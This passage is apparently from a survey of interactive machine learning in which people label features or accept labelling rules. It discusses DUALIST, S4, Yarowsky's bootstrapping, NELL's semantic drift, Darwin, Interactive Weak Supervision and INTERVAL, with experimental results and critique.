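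The training method matters at least as much. A simpler approach is to attach the person's label to a feature wherever it occurs, then train on the partly labelled text. When Druck and colleagues did this, with questions chosen by the same formula, accuracy was 60.8% on apartments and 66.2% on references, the latter 17 points below the result from labelling whole references. So asking about features is not automatically more efficient, even when the questions are quick to answer. The training method has to use the answers without assuming that a label is right everywhere the feature occurs.

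### Three people and a long wait

Druck and colleagues then tried the method with real people, but only three. One labelled apartment adverts and two labelled references. Each spent ten minutes labelling whole examples, ten labelling features one at a time, and ten labelling features in a grid that grouped related ones in fives. For single features, the screen also showed the feature in context and the model's current prediction.

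All three people trained better models by labelling features than by labelling examples. The grid helped both people who worked on references, but the person working on apartments did slightly worse with it. That person found the definitions of the apartment fields imprecise, which is why the other two worked on references. With one person on one dataset and two on the other, we can't separate the effect of the method from the habits of the people who used it.

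It also involved a lot of waiting. People labelled in two-minute rounds, and retraining the model between rounds took about four minutes for apartments and six for references. Training on whole examples was only about a minute faster, so the comparison is fair, but ten minutes of labelling meant at least 16 to 24 minutes of waiting.

Druck, Mann and McCallum had earlier run a similar test, in which three people each labelled 100 features from a fixed list and 100 documents for three topic-sorting tasks. Labelling features was 3.7 times as fast as labelling documents. On one task, telling messages about IBM computers from those about Macs, one minute of labelling features gave 80% accuracy, compared with 77% after ten minutes of labelling documents. By the end of the sessions, however, the models trained on features were on average only one percentage point more accurate than those trained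 on documents.

### DUALIST

A person who answers in three seconds shouldn't have to wait several minutes for the next batch of questions. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) introduced DUALIST, a program designed to retrain fast enough for live use. The left side of its screen shows documents to label. The right side lists words for each class ("pitcher" might appear under baseball), and the user clicks a word to accept it. Accepting a suggested word is much closer to a yes-or-no check than answering "which label, if any?" Users can also type in words of their own.

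The underlying classifier, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in each class. Every word starts with one imaginary occurrence per class, and a click adds 50 more to the class the user chose. The program first estimates labels for the unlabelled documents using only these starting counts, then recounts the words, giving each of these documents a tenth of the weight of one the user has labelled. It makes only one pass because more passes took longer and rarely helped.

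In a comparison on eight datasets, using the ten best words for each class and no labelled documents, this method took less than a second on all but the largest dataset, where it took 6.9 seconds. Generalized expectation took 327 seconds on that dataset and was less accurate on all eight. On baseball versus hockey it did no better than guessing, which is odd because Druck, Mann and McCallum reported an F1 of 0.92 on the same pair of topics with about 11 labelled words. Differences in settings may explain this. Settles also found that generalized expectation often did better than the faster method when there were more than 30 labelled words per class.

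Five members of Settles's research group tried DUALIST on three tasks: sorting university web pages, science messages and film reviews. They had six minutes per trial and could not see how accurate their classifier was. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, labelling both words and documents gave better results than labelling documents alone. Classifiers trained on both kinds of label often came within 90% of the accuracy of one trained on all the correct labels.

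The two exceptions failed for different reasons. One user labelled only four words for film reviews, typing them all in, and answered none of the program's questions. Another found words for course pages easiest to recognise, and 71% of his word labels were for that class. Some were ambiguous, such as "instructor", which also appears on the home pages of teaching staff. The classifier became biased towards course pages, and the program could not detect that the imbalance in his labels came from which words he found easy rather than from the web pages.

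DUALIST also compares checking and writing directly, unlike the timings of rule-checking on film reviews. On average, accepting a suggested word took 3.2 seconds, typing a new one took 5.9, and labelling a document took 10.8. Checking was therefore less than twice as fast as writing. Most of the time saved over labelling documents came from working with words, since even typing a new word was 4.9 seconds faster than labelling a document, and accepting a suggested one saved only another 2.7.

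The 5.9 seconds probably understates how long writing a word takes, though, because people type a word when one has come to mind. The average leaves out the times when they would have had no idea what to enter. Suggestions also ran out. Users spent most of the first three minutes on words and most of the last three on documents, apparently because they had already dealt with the obvious words.

All these users were graduate students, technology workers or researchers. Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, criticised earlier tests for relying on a handful of people, some of whom knew machine learning. They recruited 43 participants with no background in it. The participants' feature labels were noisy and inconsistent, but adding them to a small set of labelled examples consistently improved the classifiers. Adding unlabelled data sometimes made the classifiers worse.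 The study is good evidence that ordinary people know useful things about features, but it doesn't test how well they label features selected by a machine, because the participants chose the features themselves.

### Where questions about features fail

Some useful features mean nothing to the person asked to label them. If the person skips "ct", they avoid a bad guess, but the model loses a good feature. Forcing an answer can be worse. In one of Settles's simulations on news reports, the classifier became less accurate when the number of labelled features rose from 10 to 100, because the oracle had to label words such as "south" (for company acquisitions) and "proven" (for gold).

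Useful features are harder to find for film reviews than for sports messages. Druck, Mann and McCallum used a program that groups words by topic to suggest 50 features for film reviews. Their simulated labeller could label only about five of them, and the resulting classifier did about as well as one trained on 20 labelled reviews. For baseball versus hockey, the same procedure gave about 11 usable features, and the classifier matched one trained on 40 labelled documents. A topic program presumably finds words that separate war films from comedies, which are little help in separating good films from bad. When a program that knew the correct labels picked the 50 words for film reviews, the classifier matched one trained on 150 reviews, so the reviews did contain useful words that the topic program had missed.

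Asking about features also depends on people recognising the useful ones. In the tests with real people, all three participants labelled nearly every feature that the simulated labeller marked as relevant, but those tasks involved topics with obvious keywords such as "nasa" and "hockey". A person asked what "still" indicates about a film would probably skip it, even though it was one of the better words in Pang and colleagues' list.

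Other words have a clear meaning, but it changes with context. A feature's label describes its average use, so "superb" counts in favour of a film even in "hardly superb". The right label also depends on which categories the classifier has to separate. "Storm" is a good sign that a news report is about a hurricane, but it appears in 50% of the reports on Hurricane Mitch and 75% of those on Hurricane George in Raghavan and colleagues' collection, so it is little help in telling the two apart.

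Showing the word in a few sentences helps with this. So does collecting features while people read whole documents, since someone who has just read a review can easily mark the words that revealed its label. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with Feature Feedback*, describe this feedback as taking essentially no extra effort. But that is true only because the person has already read the document, and the main attraction of asking about single words was avoiding that reading.

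*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) is a mathematical study of a related kind of question. Its learner justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. If the learner calls a horse a zebra because the horse resembles an earlier zebra, the teacher corrects the label and adds that the new animal has no stripes. The paper constructs a problem in which, if the teacher always answers consistently, the learner makes at most one mistake with this feedback, but there is no limit on its mistakes with labels alone.

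The guarantee is less robust if the teacher makes mistakes. With ordinary labels, a problem that is learnable from a perfect teacher is also learnable from an imperfect one, meaning that the learner's error rate approaches that of the best available rule. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this doesn't hold in general for feature feedback, although it does for some problems. Their counterexample is an artificial worst case built with a technique from cryptography, so it is little evidence of how often a real person's mislabelled word would do serious damage. But it does rule out a general way of adapting any method that works with perfect answers about features to cope with bad ones.

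Finally, the method needs features that people can name. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes earlier work on feature questions in active learning as limited to text, where keywords are fairly intuitive, and proposes that people rank an example's features by importance instead. This could extend the method to a table of medical measurements, whose columns have names. It would not help with a photograph described only by its pixels, because nobody can say which animal a particular pixel indicates. Someone would first have to supply a vocabulary of features such as "stripes". Much of the work that AI systems now produce has a similar problem. For example, a proof's validity depends on how each step follows from the ones before it, which a list of its words would not show.

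## Starting from a small seed and checking what the model proposes

In DUALIST and the systems before it, a person labelled or accepted every feature that the classifier used as evidence. Lang and Poon designed S4 to automate most of that work. It starts from a few seed rules, adds new ones when its own predictions strongly support them, and sends doubtful ones to a person for review.

### Rules as weighted evidence

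S4 extends deep probabilistic logic, a training method from Wang and Poon's *Deep Probabilistic Logic* (2018). The method combines weighted rules, which express what people know about a task, with a neural network that learns the task from the text. Nobody has labelled the text, so the method treats the correct label of each film review as a hidden variable and assigns a probability to each possible label.

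A rule with weight w multiplies the odds of the label it favours by e^w on every review it matches. Lang and Poon started each rule at w = 2.2, and e^2.2 is about 9. With no other evidence, the rule "superb, so positive" therefore puts the odds that a matching review is positive at 9 to 1, or 90%. A second positive rule raises them to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, while a negative rule of the same weight cancels the first. The network's prediction enters as one more factor:

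P(y) ∝ p(y | x) × Π e^w

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for review x, and the product runs over the rules that match x and favour y. If the network gives a review containing "superb" a 30% chance of being positive, the combined odds of a positive label are 3/7 × 9, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 79%.

Training alternates between estimating the labels and learning from the estimates:

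1. Combine the rules and the network's predictions into a probability for every label.
2. Train the network on those probabilities, as in other weak supervision.
3. Adjust the weights. A rule loses weight if the combined estimates agree with it less often than the rules alone would predict, and gains weight if they agree more often.

Lang and Poon went through these steps three times in each training run. Their network was BERT, a language model that had already learned a good deal of English from Wikipedia.

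The third step can weaken a bad rule, but the network is not an independent check on the rules. It was trained on labels that the rules helped produce, so its predictions will probably come to match a rule such as "Spielberg, so positive".

Rules can also concern several labels at once. Wang and Poon's running example is searching medical papers for drugs that treat tumours with particular gene mutations. One rule favours any passage that mentions a drug and a gene listed together in a database, such as gefitinib and EGFR. Another counts against passages that look like citations. A third is that at least one of the passages mentioning a listed pair describes the relation.

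### Adding what is certain, asking about what isn't

S4 wraps a loop around this training method:

1. Train with the seed rules.
2. Score the possible new rules, add the best one without asking anyone, and train again. Repeat until a new rule changes fewer than 1% of the labels that the rules by themselves would give.
3. Choose one feature and ask a person which label it indicates, if any. If the person picks a label, add the rule.
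4. Return to step 2, and stop asking when the budget of questions runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 can use the same score in opposite directions. For each word, the program averages the current label probabilities over all the reviews that contain it, then computes the entropy of that average. With two labels, the entropy runs from 0 to 1 bit. Some invented averages show what happens:

| Word | Average probability of positive | Entropy | What S4 does |
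|---|---|---|---|
| "waste" | 5% | 0.29 | Adds "waste, so negative" by itself |
| "predictable" | 25% | 0.81 | Nothing yet |
| "haunting" | 52% | 1.00 | Asks a person |

Adding the rule "haunting, so positive" without asking a person would be little better than guessing. The person's answer also changes the prediction a lot, since a rule of weight 2.2 moves a review from 52% to 91% but moves one already at 95% only to 99%. Asking about "waste" would therefore use up a question on a word the model can already mostly classify. Adding the "waste" rule automatically is still useful, because the network scores some reviews containing the word near 50%, and the rule pushes those towards negative.

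A word such as "the" also averages close to 50%, at the high end of this scale, because it appears in nearly every review. Druck and colleagues found the same flaw with "and". S4 considers only the most frequent 2.5% of features, which keeps out rare words but not "the". Lang and Poon don't report how many of the questions led to a new rule, so the acceptance rate p in the break-even condition is unknown.

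For the automatic step, they tried simpler scores first. They found that choosing words that occur much more often under one label "often leads to very noisy proposals", because a word can be common in good reviews without being a reason for the verdict. Their main experiments used the network's attention weights, which indicate how heavily each word counts in the final classification. A word scores highly if it gets a lot of attention in reviews that are probably positive and little in those that are probably negative, or the reverse. "Spielberg" might appear mostly in positive reviews and still score poorly because the network gives it little weight.

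S4 can also propose rules about pairs of reviews. It looks for two reviews that have become much more similar during training, by the network's internal measure, and adds a rule that they share a label. One such rule paired a remark that a film "is no 'Waterboy!'" with praise for a sequel that equalled the original. The pairing makes sense to anyone who knows that *The Waterboy* has a bad reputation, but hardly anyone would have written the rule, since the 6,920 training reviews form about 24 million pairs.

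### Six words and twenty questions

Lang and Poon tested S4 on the IMDb reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of shorter reviews with more sarcasm and nested negation. A six-word seed had three words for each label. The table gives the percentage of test reviews the network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Seed words | Seed only | With automatic word rules | With automatic pair rules too | With 20 questions too |
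|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 6 | 80.7 | 85.5 | – | 85.6 |
| IMDb | 20 | 78.9 | 86.4 | – | 86.9 |
| IMDb | 40 | 85.2 | 86.6 | – | 86.8 |
| Stanford | 6 | 57.2 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| Stanford | 20 | 72.4 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Stanford | 40 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |

The same network scored 91.0% on IMDb when trained on all 25,000 correct labels, and 90.9% on Stanford when trained on all 6,920. On IMDb, six well-chosen words and some automatic rules came within about six points of full supervision.

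Nobody was timed, but we can estimate the time roughly from the DUALIST measurements. At 5.9 seconds to type a word and 3.2 to accept one, six seed words and 20 questions would take under two minutes. Labelling all the IMDb reviews at 24.3 seconds each would take 169 hours. A fairer comparison is with ordinary self-training from a few labelled reviews. On IMDb, 100 labels (about 40 minutes of work) gave 69.9%, far below S4, but 1,000 labels (just under seven hours) gave 88.5%, better than any version of S4. On Stanford, 100 labels gave 81.8%, slightly more than S4 with six seed words and 20 questions, and its short reviews probably take only a few seconds each to label. S4's advantage is therefore greatest when examples are long and the expert has minutes rather than hours.

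Almost none of the IMDb gain came from the questions, which added 0.1 points with six seed words, or about 25 of the 25,000 test reviews. On Stanford, also with six seed words, the questions added 5.2 points, or about 95 of 1,821 reviews. With larger seeds, the Stanford scores fell by 0.7 and 0.9 points after the questions. Those drops are only 13 and 16 reviews and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the questions had stopped helping than that they did harm.

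Lang and Poon also ran S4 with questions but no automatic rules:

| Dataset | Seed words | No questions | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 6 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| IMDb | 20 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| IMDb | 40 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Stanford | 6 | 57.2 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| Stanford | 20 | 72.4 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Stanford | 40 | 77.0 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

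They write that automatic rules alone beat 20 questions alone on both datasets. Their figures contradict this for Stanford with six seed words, where the questions gave 77.1% and the automatic word rules 73.0%. With 20 seed words the two are nearly tied, at 83.4% and 83.3%.

The comparison also depends on how the automatic rules are scored. The questions always used entropy, while the automatic rules in these results used attention. When Lang and Poon scored the automatic rules by entropy too, the IMDb result reversed, and questions alone won at every seed size by 0.6 to 0.9 points. On Stanford, entropy raised the automatic score with six seed words to 77.2%, level with the questions, and the automatic rules won by 1.7 points with the larger seeds. Neither approach is clearly better, but matching the questions is a good result for the automatic rules because they need no human time.

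Most of the accuracy gain came from the first five answers. On Stanford with six seed words, the first five raised accuracy by 14 points and the next 15 raised it by about six. With 40 seed words, the first five added seven points and the next 15 added nothing. Checking seems to help most when the seed is small, the task is hard and the model still gets a lot wrong. On IMDb, the automatic rules had already captured most of what 20 answers could add.

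Even then, correct answers do not always help. On IMDb with six seed words, the first five questions lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, although the simulated oracle answered from the correct labels. Enlarging the seed from six words to 20 had a similar effect. Lang and Poon suggest the larger seed was noisier, which is plausible because a word can favour one label on average and still mislabel many reviews.

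Using an oracle also limits what the experiments can show about people. A real expert would have missed some useful words that the oracle accepted and let in some bad ones. The experiments don't measure how much those errors would matter or how long the expert would take. They do show that validated rules help in some conditions. But Lang and Poon did not compare their questions with randomly chosen ones, so the evidence for asking about uncertain words in particular comes from earlier work, such as that of Druck and colleagues.

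Human answers might have helped a great deal more on a third dataset, which sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, but Lang and Poon report no test of them there. A seed of 100 words gave 41.7% accuracy, and automatic rules raised that to 52.3%, still 27 points below the 79.8% from training on 140,000 correct labels. Lang and Poon also gave the automatically found rules to Snorkel, a popular weak-supervision system, and its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 44.2%. That is still eight points below S4, so the training method contributed as well as the rules.

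### How good the seed has to be

To test a weaker seed, Lang and Poon drew ten words for each label at random from the oracle's 100 best, and repeated this ten times on IMDb. Accuracy from the seed alone averaged 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. After S4 added its automatic rules, accuracy averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Starting from the 20 best words had led to 86.4%, so S4 made up for nearly all of the weaker seed's disadvantage.

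They conclude that S4 is robust to noise in the seed, but the test supports only the narrower claim that it tolerates weak seeds. Even the random words favoured the correct label, so the test didn't include the kind of mistake an expert might make, such as choosing a word that actually favours the other label.

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) compares different ways of getting a seed for a program that tells apart the two meanings of words such as "plant", which can be a living thing or a factory. For one seed, Yarowsky took 7,538 sentences containing "plant" and labelled those with "life" nearby as living and those with "manufacturing" nearby as factories. This labelled 82 sentences as living and 106 as factories, leaving 98% unlabelled.

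The program then looked for other words that separated the two small groups, and found that "animal" indicates a living plant and "equipment" a factory. It used these words to label more sentences, kept the high-confidence labels, and searched again. After several rounds it had added "flower", "union" and "car", and the seed words were no longer among its strongest clues. Growing many labels from a small seed in this way is called bootstrapping.

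Yarowsky tried three kinds of seed on 12 ambiguous words:

- One defining word for each meaning gave an average accuracy of 90.6%.
- Words that a program extracted from dictionary definitions gave 94.8%.
- For the last kind, a program listed 30 to 60 words that often occur near the ambiguous one, and a person marked which meaning each indicated. This gave 95.5% and typically took under two minutes.

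Training on sentences labelled by hand gave 96.1%, so two minutes of checking did nearly as well. This is better evidence for checking than anything in S4, because a person actually did the checking and the alternative was a seed of the kind people would write. However, much of the gap between two-word seeds and the checked list comes from the word "sake", which can mean benefit or a Japanese drink. For "sake", the two-word seed gave 59.6%, worse than always guessing the more common meaning (82.8%), while the checked list gave 96.1%. Leaving out "sake" raises the average for two-word seeds to 93.5%. A short seed was usually good enough, but bootstrapping did not correct the errors when it wasn't.

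### How one wrong rule leads to others

The "sake" result is probably a case of semantic drift, in which early errors lead a bootstrapping system to learn further errors, until a category no longer means what its designers intended. Yarowsky's program had several defences against this. A sentence kept its label only while the program remained confident about it, so later evidence could return it to the unlabelled pool. Because a word nearly always keeps one meaning throughout a document, the program could also correct a stray label by looking at the others in the same document. A seed word could even become evidence for the other meaning if it conflicted with most of the other seeds. But he notes that some strong clues can become firmly attached to the wrong meaning, so he periodically widened the stretch of text that the program examined and randomly varied the confidence it required.

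The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) had weaker safeguards and a much larger task. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes how it collected facts from the web around the clock. It began with 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, each with 10 to 15 examples. In 67 days it accepted 242,453 facts. Judges checked a sample of 100 facts from each of three successive periods and found that precision fell from 90% to 71% and then to 57%. At 57% precision, about 33,000 of the 76,116 facts from the final period were wrong.

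One error shows how drift works. NELL had correctly filed "cookies" under baked goods. It then found web sentences saying that cookies "are enabled in" a browser, and learned "X are enabled in" as a pattern that indicates baked goods. The pattern also matched "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on a computer. A single pattern gave a candidate a probability of only 50%, too low for acceptance. But a separate component that classified phrases by their spelling had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods. NELL accepted candidates that more than one component proposed, so it classified persistent cookies as a baked good, and it had no way to withdraw a fact after accepting it.

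The designers had relied on components making independent errors. Here both components had learned from the same earlier fact, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Deep probabilistic logic has the same weakness when its network agrees with the rules used to train it.

Drift explains only part of the decline. Carlson and colleagues point out that the easiest facts came first, so later ones would have been less accurate anyway. The decline was also uneven. Of 14 categories and relations that the judges examined separately, nine were still more than 90% accurate in the final period. Accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero as the program filled the category with fragments of advertising from casino websites.

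NELL did have a human checker. Every ten rounds, this person reviewed newly proposed rules for inferring one fact from others. One rejected rule implied that blogs in the media sector were New York newspapers. The person approved 92% of the rules, and each review took only a few minutes. But these rules were the sole source of just 1,914 facts, under 1% of the total, and NELL added patterns such as "X are enabled in" without human review. The checking was excellent by the break-even condition, with a high p and a small v, but it was in the wrong place to do much about the errors that mattered.

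Carlson and colleagues proposed asking a person about individual patterns instead. The pattern "X are enabled in" matched only a few known baked goods. A program could detect that warning sign, and a person could then reject the pattern in seconds. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day but had not yet tested the approach. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a later account of the project, describes a "domino effect" of mistakes that began with internet cookies. In response, the team spent a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct. By then the program held nearly 440,000 facts, and a person could read only a tiny fraction of them in that time, so such a brief review can work only if many errors share a source that a person can find and remove.

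S4 has some protection from drift, since training can reduce the weight of a bad rule and attention scores filter out some coincidences. Its questions offer limited protection because they cover the words the model is least certain about, while drift produces rules the model is confident about, which S4 adds without human review. To catch a mistake like the persistent cookies, a person would have to check some of the confident rules too, even though most of those answers would give the model no new information.

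## Accepting or rejecting whole labelling rules

In S4, a person decides which label, if any, a word indicates. Other systems propose a complete rule, including the label, so the person only has to decide whether to use it.

Galhotra, Golshan and Tan (2019), in *Adaptive Rule Discovery for Labeling Text Data*, built a system of this kind called Darwin. One of their tasks was to find messages in which hotel guests asked for directions or transport. Only 3.8% of the 15,300 messages did so, so someone labelling messages at random would read about 26 to find one. Darwin starts from a seed rule, such as "contains 'best way to get to'", and trains a rough classifier on the matching messages. It generates candidate rules by adding words to accepted rules or dropping words from them, and by looking for other phrases in the messages that the classifier scores highly. A person sees each candidate with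 five matching messages and answers yes or no. Darwin got from "best way to get to" to "shuttle to" this way. Another useful word is "bart", the name of a Californian rail service. Someone from elsewhere would be unlikely to think of it, but could probably work out its meaning from the messages.

On four other datasets, a simulated oracle accepted every rule whose precision was at least 80%. For the hotel messages, paid crowd workers judged 2,600 candidate rules, with three workers on each. A verdict took 23 seconds on average, nearly as long as labelling an IMDb review. Fewer than ten of the 69 rules the workers accepted were bad, which is a tiny share of the bad candidates they saw but could be as much as 13% of the accepted rules.

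Galhotra and colleagues blame the small samples for these mistakes. A rule with 40% precision would label at least three of five sampled messages correctly about 32% of the time. With 20 messages, the chance of at least 12 correct labels falls to 6%, but the worker has four times as much to read.

### Predicting what a person would accept

Someone who judges 100 or 200 rules sees only a small part of the thousands that a program can generate. Interactive Weak Supervision, the system behind the film-review timings, uses each verdict to predict the person's verdicts on the rest. It works as follows:

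1. The designers choose a template. For text, Boecking and colleagues used "if the document contains this word, give it this label". The program fills the template with every word that is neither very common nor very rare, paired with each label.
2. The person judges a few rules as useful or not useful, where useful means right more often than random guessing.
3. Fifty small neural networks learn from those verdicts to predict the person's answer for every other rule. Their input for each rule is a compressed record of which documents it labels and how. Rules that label similar documents therefore get similar predictions, so accepting "superb" can make "wonderful" look better too.
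4. The program chooses the next rule to ask about, and the cycle repeats until the budget of questions runs out.

To choose the next rule, the program treats the predicted chance of approval as an estimate of the rule's accuracy. This is crude, because a person who followed the instructions perfectly would approve a 60% accurate rule every time, but it worked well in the experiments. The program wants to know which rules are more than 70% accurate, so it asks where it is least sure on which side of that line a rule falls. If the 50 predictions have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the threshold r is 0.7, the score is

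1.96σ − |μ − r|.

The score is positive when the threshold lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Some invented figures show the effect:

| Rule | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb, so positive" | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| "still, so positive" | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| "camera, so negative" | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

The program would ask about "still". It can already accept "superb" and discard "camera" with some confidence.

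### Using rules that nobody has seen

At the end, the program could keep every rule with a predicted accuracy above 70%, including rules that no person has seen. It can therefore accept far more than a few hundred rules on the basis of a few hundred verdicts. But a mistaken verdict can also do more harm, because it raises or lowers the predicted accuracy of similar rules.

The stricter option is to keep only rules that a person has seen and accepted, which Boecking and colleagues recommend where security or the law requires it. Asking about borderline rules then makes less sense, because the person will reject many of them. The strict version instead proposes the rule with the highest predicted chance of approval, to keep p high in the earlier formulas.

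Simulations on six text tasks compared two versions of the method with labelling documents one at a time and with Snuba, a system that builds rules automatically from labelled examples. The version that also used unseen rules clearly beat these alternatives on five tasks and tied for best on the sixth. The strict version did about as well on four tasks and was competitive on the other two. People tried only the strict version on text, so the best text results come from simulations that used an oracle with access to each rule's accuracy.

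### A broad rule or an accurate one

If the final set of rules has to stay small, the program ranks the rules above the threshold by their gain per text, (2α − 1)c, where α is the estimated precision and c the coverage. Suppose one rule is 90% accurate on 2% of texts and another is 70% accurate on 10%. The first scores 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and the second 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the second ranks higher, although it makes 15 times as many mistakes. On 25,000 reviews, the first gives 450 correct labels and 50 wrong ones, and the second gives 1,750 correct and 750 wrong.

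Without a threshold, the formula would rank some very poor rules too highly. A rule that is 60% accurate on 30% of texts scores 0.06, more than either of the other two. Boecking and colleagues exclude such rules because the statistical model that combines the labels can easily treat a rule slightly better than guessing as slightly worse.

If m rules have equal weights and the same score s, the theorem behind the ranking guarantees that the combined labels have an accuracy of at least

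1 − exp(−ms²/2).

The theorem assumes that the rules make their errors independently and are equally accurate on both classes. Even then, the guarantee is weak. With s = 0.04, it takes about 870 rules to guarantee an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing. The theorem gives a reason to prefer one rule over another, but it doesn't predict how accurate the labels will be.

### Two hundred verdicts from real people

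For Amazon reviews, the nine computer scientists from the earlier timings took a median of 4.2 seconds to judge a rule and 7.9 seconds to label a review. The gap was much larger for IMDb, where the medians were 3.2 and 19 seconds. After 200 rule judgements, the classifiers performed as well as ones trained on about 600 labelled reviews for Amazon and more than 1,000 for IMDb.

Using the mean times, which include the occasional slow answer, 200 verdicts take 28 minutes on Amazon and 20 on IMDb. Labelling the equivalent numbers of reviews would take an hour and 43 minutes for Amazon and at least six and three-quarter hours for IMDb. If anything, this comparison is hard on the rules. The review labels came from the true ratings, whereas real people would have made some mistakes. On the other hand, the program had some help at the start, when its first questions included four rules already known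 to be 70–75% accurate. (The method that labelled reviews also started with some known labels.)

The rules that people accepted most often used words such as "wonderful" and "awful", which anyone could have thought of without help. Some of the most accurate accepted rules used less obvious words. "Captures" indicated a positive film review, and "redeeming" a negative one, presumably because reviewers complain that films have no redeeming features. It is unclear how much these less obvious rules added to what people could have written unaided.

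The conditions also made the rules easy to judge. Boecking and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that most English speakers could judge, and each rule was very simple because it concerned only one word. Computer scientists may find it easier than other specialists to accept that a rule that is often wrong can still be useful. A task with many categories would be harder, since pairing each word with 20 possible labels produces 20 candidate rules per word.

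In another of their experiments, on finding sports photographs, the rules were harder to take in. Each rule gave the same label to a group of similar images. To judge a rule, a person looked at up to 20 images from the core of the group and 15 others, which took 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds to label a single image. People still judged the rules well, and their classifiers came close to those from the simulated oracle. This was also the only experiment in which the program used real people's verdicts to accept rules those people had not seen. But judging a rule was no longer quicker than labelling an image, so any saving had to come from the number of images each rule covered.

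### Asking about rules and examples together

A person who has just read a text should find it easier to judge a rule about it. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) used this idea in INTERVAL, a system described in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*. An expert labels one text, and the system then proposes a rule that matches the text and gives the same label. For example, after a news report about India's prime minister was labelled "world", INTERVAL proposed that "prime minister" indicates world news, and the expert accepted the rule. The expert rejected a similar rule for "international" because the word is also common in business news.

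INTERVAL's rules can use a language model's predictions as well as the words in the text. INTERVAL gives the model the text followed by "Overall, the experience is" and a blank to fill in. A rule might then label a restaurant review negative if "terrible" is among the model's ten most likely words for the blank. Such a rule can catch "I won't go back", which contains no obviously negative word.

The researchers tested INTERVAL on six datasets, starting with 20 labelled texts per class. With 100 questions, 50 for labels and 50 for verdicts on rules, its average F1 was 82.8 out of 100. Using all 100 questions for labels gave 76.1, which INTERVAL matched with only ten questions. With rules alone it scored 78.2, so combining the two kinds of question worked better than using either alone.

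They also calculated how much of the labelling budget a verdict could use before labelling alone did as well as INTERVAL. On Yelp reviews, INTERVAL kept its advantage as long as a verdict used no more of the budget than nine labels. At that rate, a budget of 100 labels covers only ten labels and ten verdicts. The limit averaged 5.2 labels across the six datasets and fell to 2 on TREC, a collection of questions sorted by the type of answer they need.

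However, the expert who answered these questions was simulated. It checked each rule against the true labels of all the texts the rule matched, and accepted the rule if it labelled enough of them correctly. A real expert would see a handful of texts at most, and could make the same mistakes as Darwin's crowd workers. Some of the rules are also much harder to judge than a rule based on a single word. One labels a message as spam if it contains a number and a language model's likely completions of "The following SMS message asks for" include "information". Karamanolakis and colleagues say that a test with real specialists would have been too expensive. The result shows that an accurate verdict on a rule is worth several labels, but we don't know how accurate people's verdicts would be or what they would cost.

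The same experiments are much less favourable to Interactive Weak Supervision than Boecking and colleagues' own. With 100 verdicts, it scored about 75, no better than labelling 100 randomly chosen texts. The 20 labelled texts per class may have already given the classifier much of the information that single-word rules could add. Some of the tasks also had four or six classes instead of two.

### Does precision matter more than coverage?

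Before building INTERVAL, its designers studied rules that experts had written for the same datasets. They trained more than 1,000 classifiers per dataset on different subsets of these rules, combining the rules in several ways. They then predicted each classifier's performance by fitting the formula p^w × c^(1−w), where p and c are the precision and coverage of the combined rules. The weight on precision, w, was above one half on every dataset, ranging from 0.54 to 1.00, so they conclude that precision matters more than coverage.

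This seems to contradict the ranking that placed the rule with 70% accuracy above the one with 90%. The table compares the two formulas, using the Yelp weight of 0.78. The first two rows are the rules from the earlier example, and the last two are invented sets of rules with much higher coverage.

| | Precision | Coverage | (2p − 1)c | p^0.78 × c^0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rule | 90% | 2% | 0.016 | 0.39 |
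| Broad rule | 70% | 10% | 0.040 | 0.46 |
| Accurate set | 90% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Broad set | 70% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.68 |

The formulas agree in both comparisons. The broad rule wins because it covers five times as many texts, which outweighs its lower precision. Coverage differs by a factor of only 1.5 between the two sets, so the more precise set wins. The second formula would rank the accurate rule higher only if w were above about 0.86, and of the six datasets, only SMS, a spam-filtering task, had a weight that high. The researchers fitted this formula to whole sets, so it may not apply to single rules, but the two findings are at least compatible.

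They also concern different outcomes. The ranking is about the accuracy of the combined labels, whereas Karamanolakis and colleagues measured the classifier trained on them. They found that better labels did not always produce a better classifier. On YouTube comments, some sets of rules with an F1 below 0.2 led to classifiers that scored above 0.8. This is possible because a classifier can learn from a few well-labelled texts and then handle those that no rule matches. It can therefore make up for missing labels more easily than for wrong ones. It is sensible to accept broad rules early, while most texts have no label, and become stricter later. The researchers suggest prioritising precision once the rules cover more than half of the texts.

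### Rules written by language models

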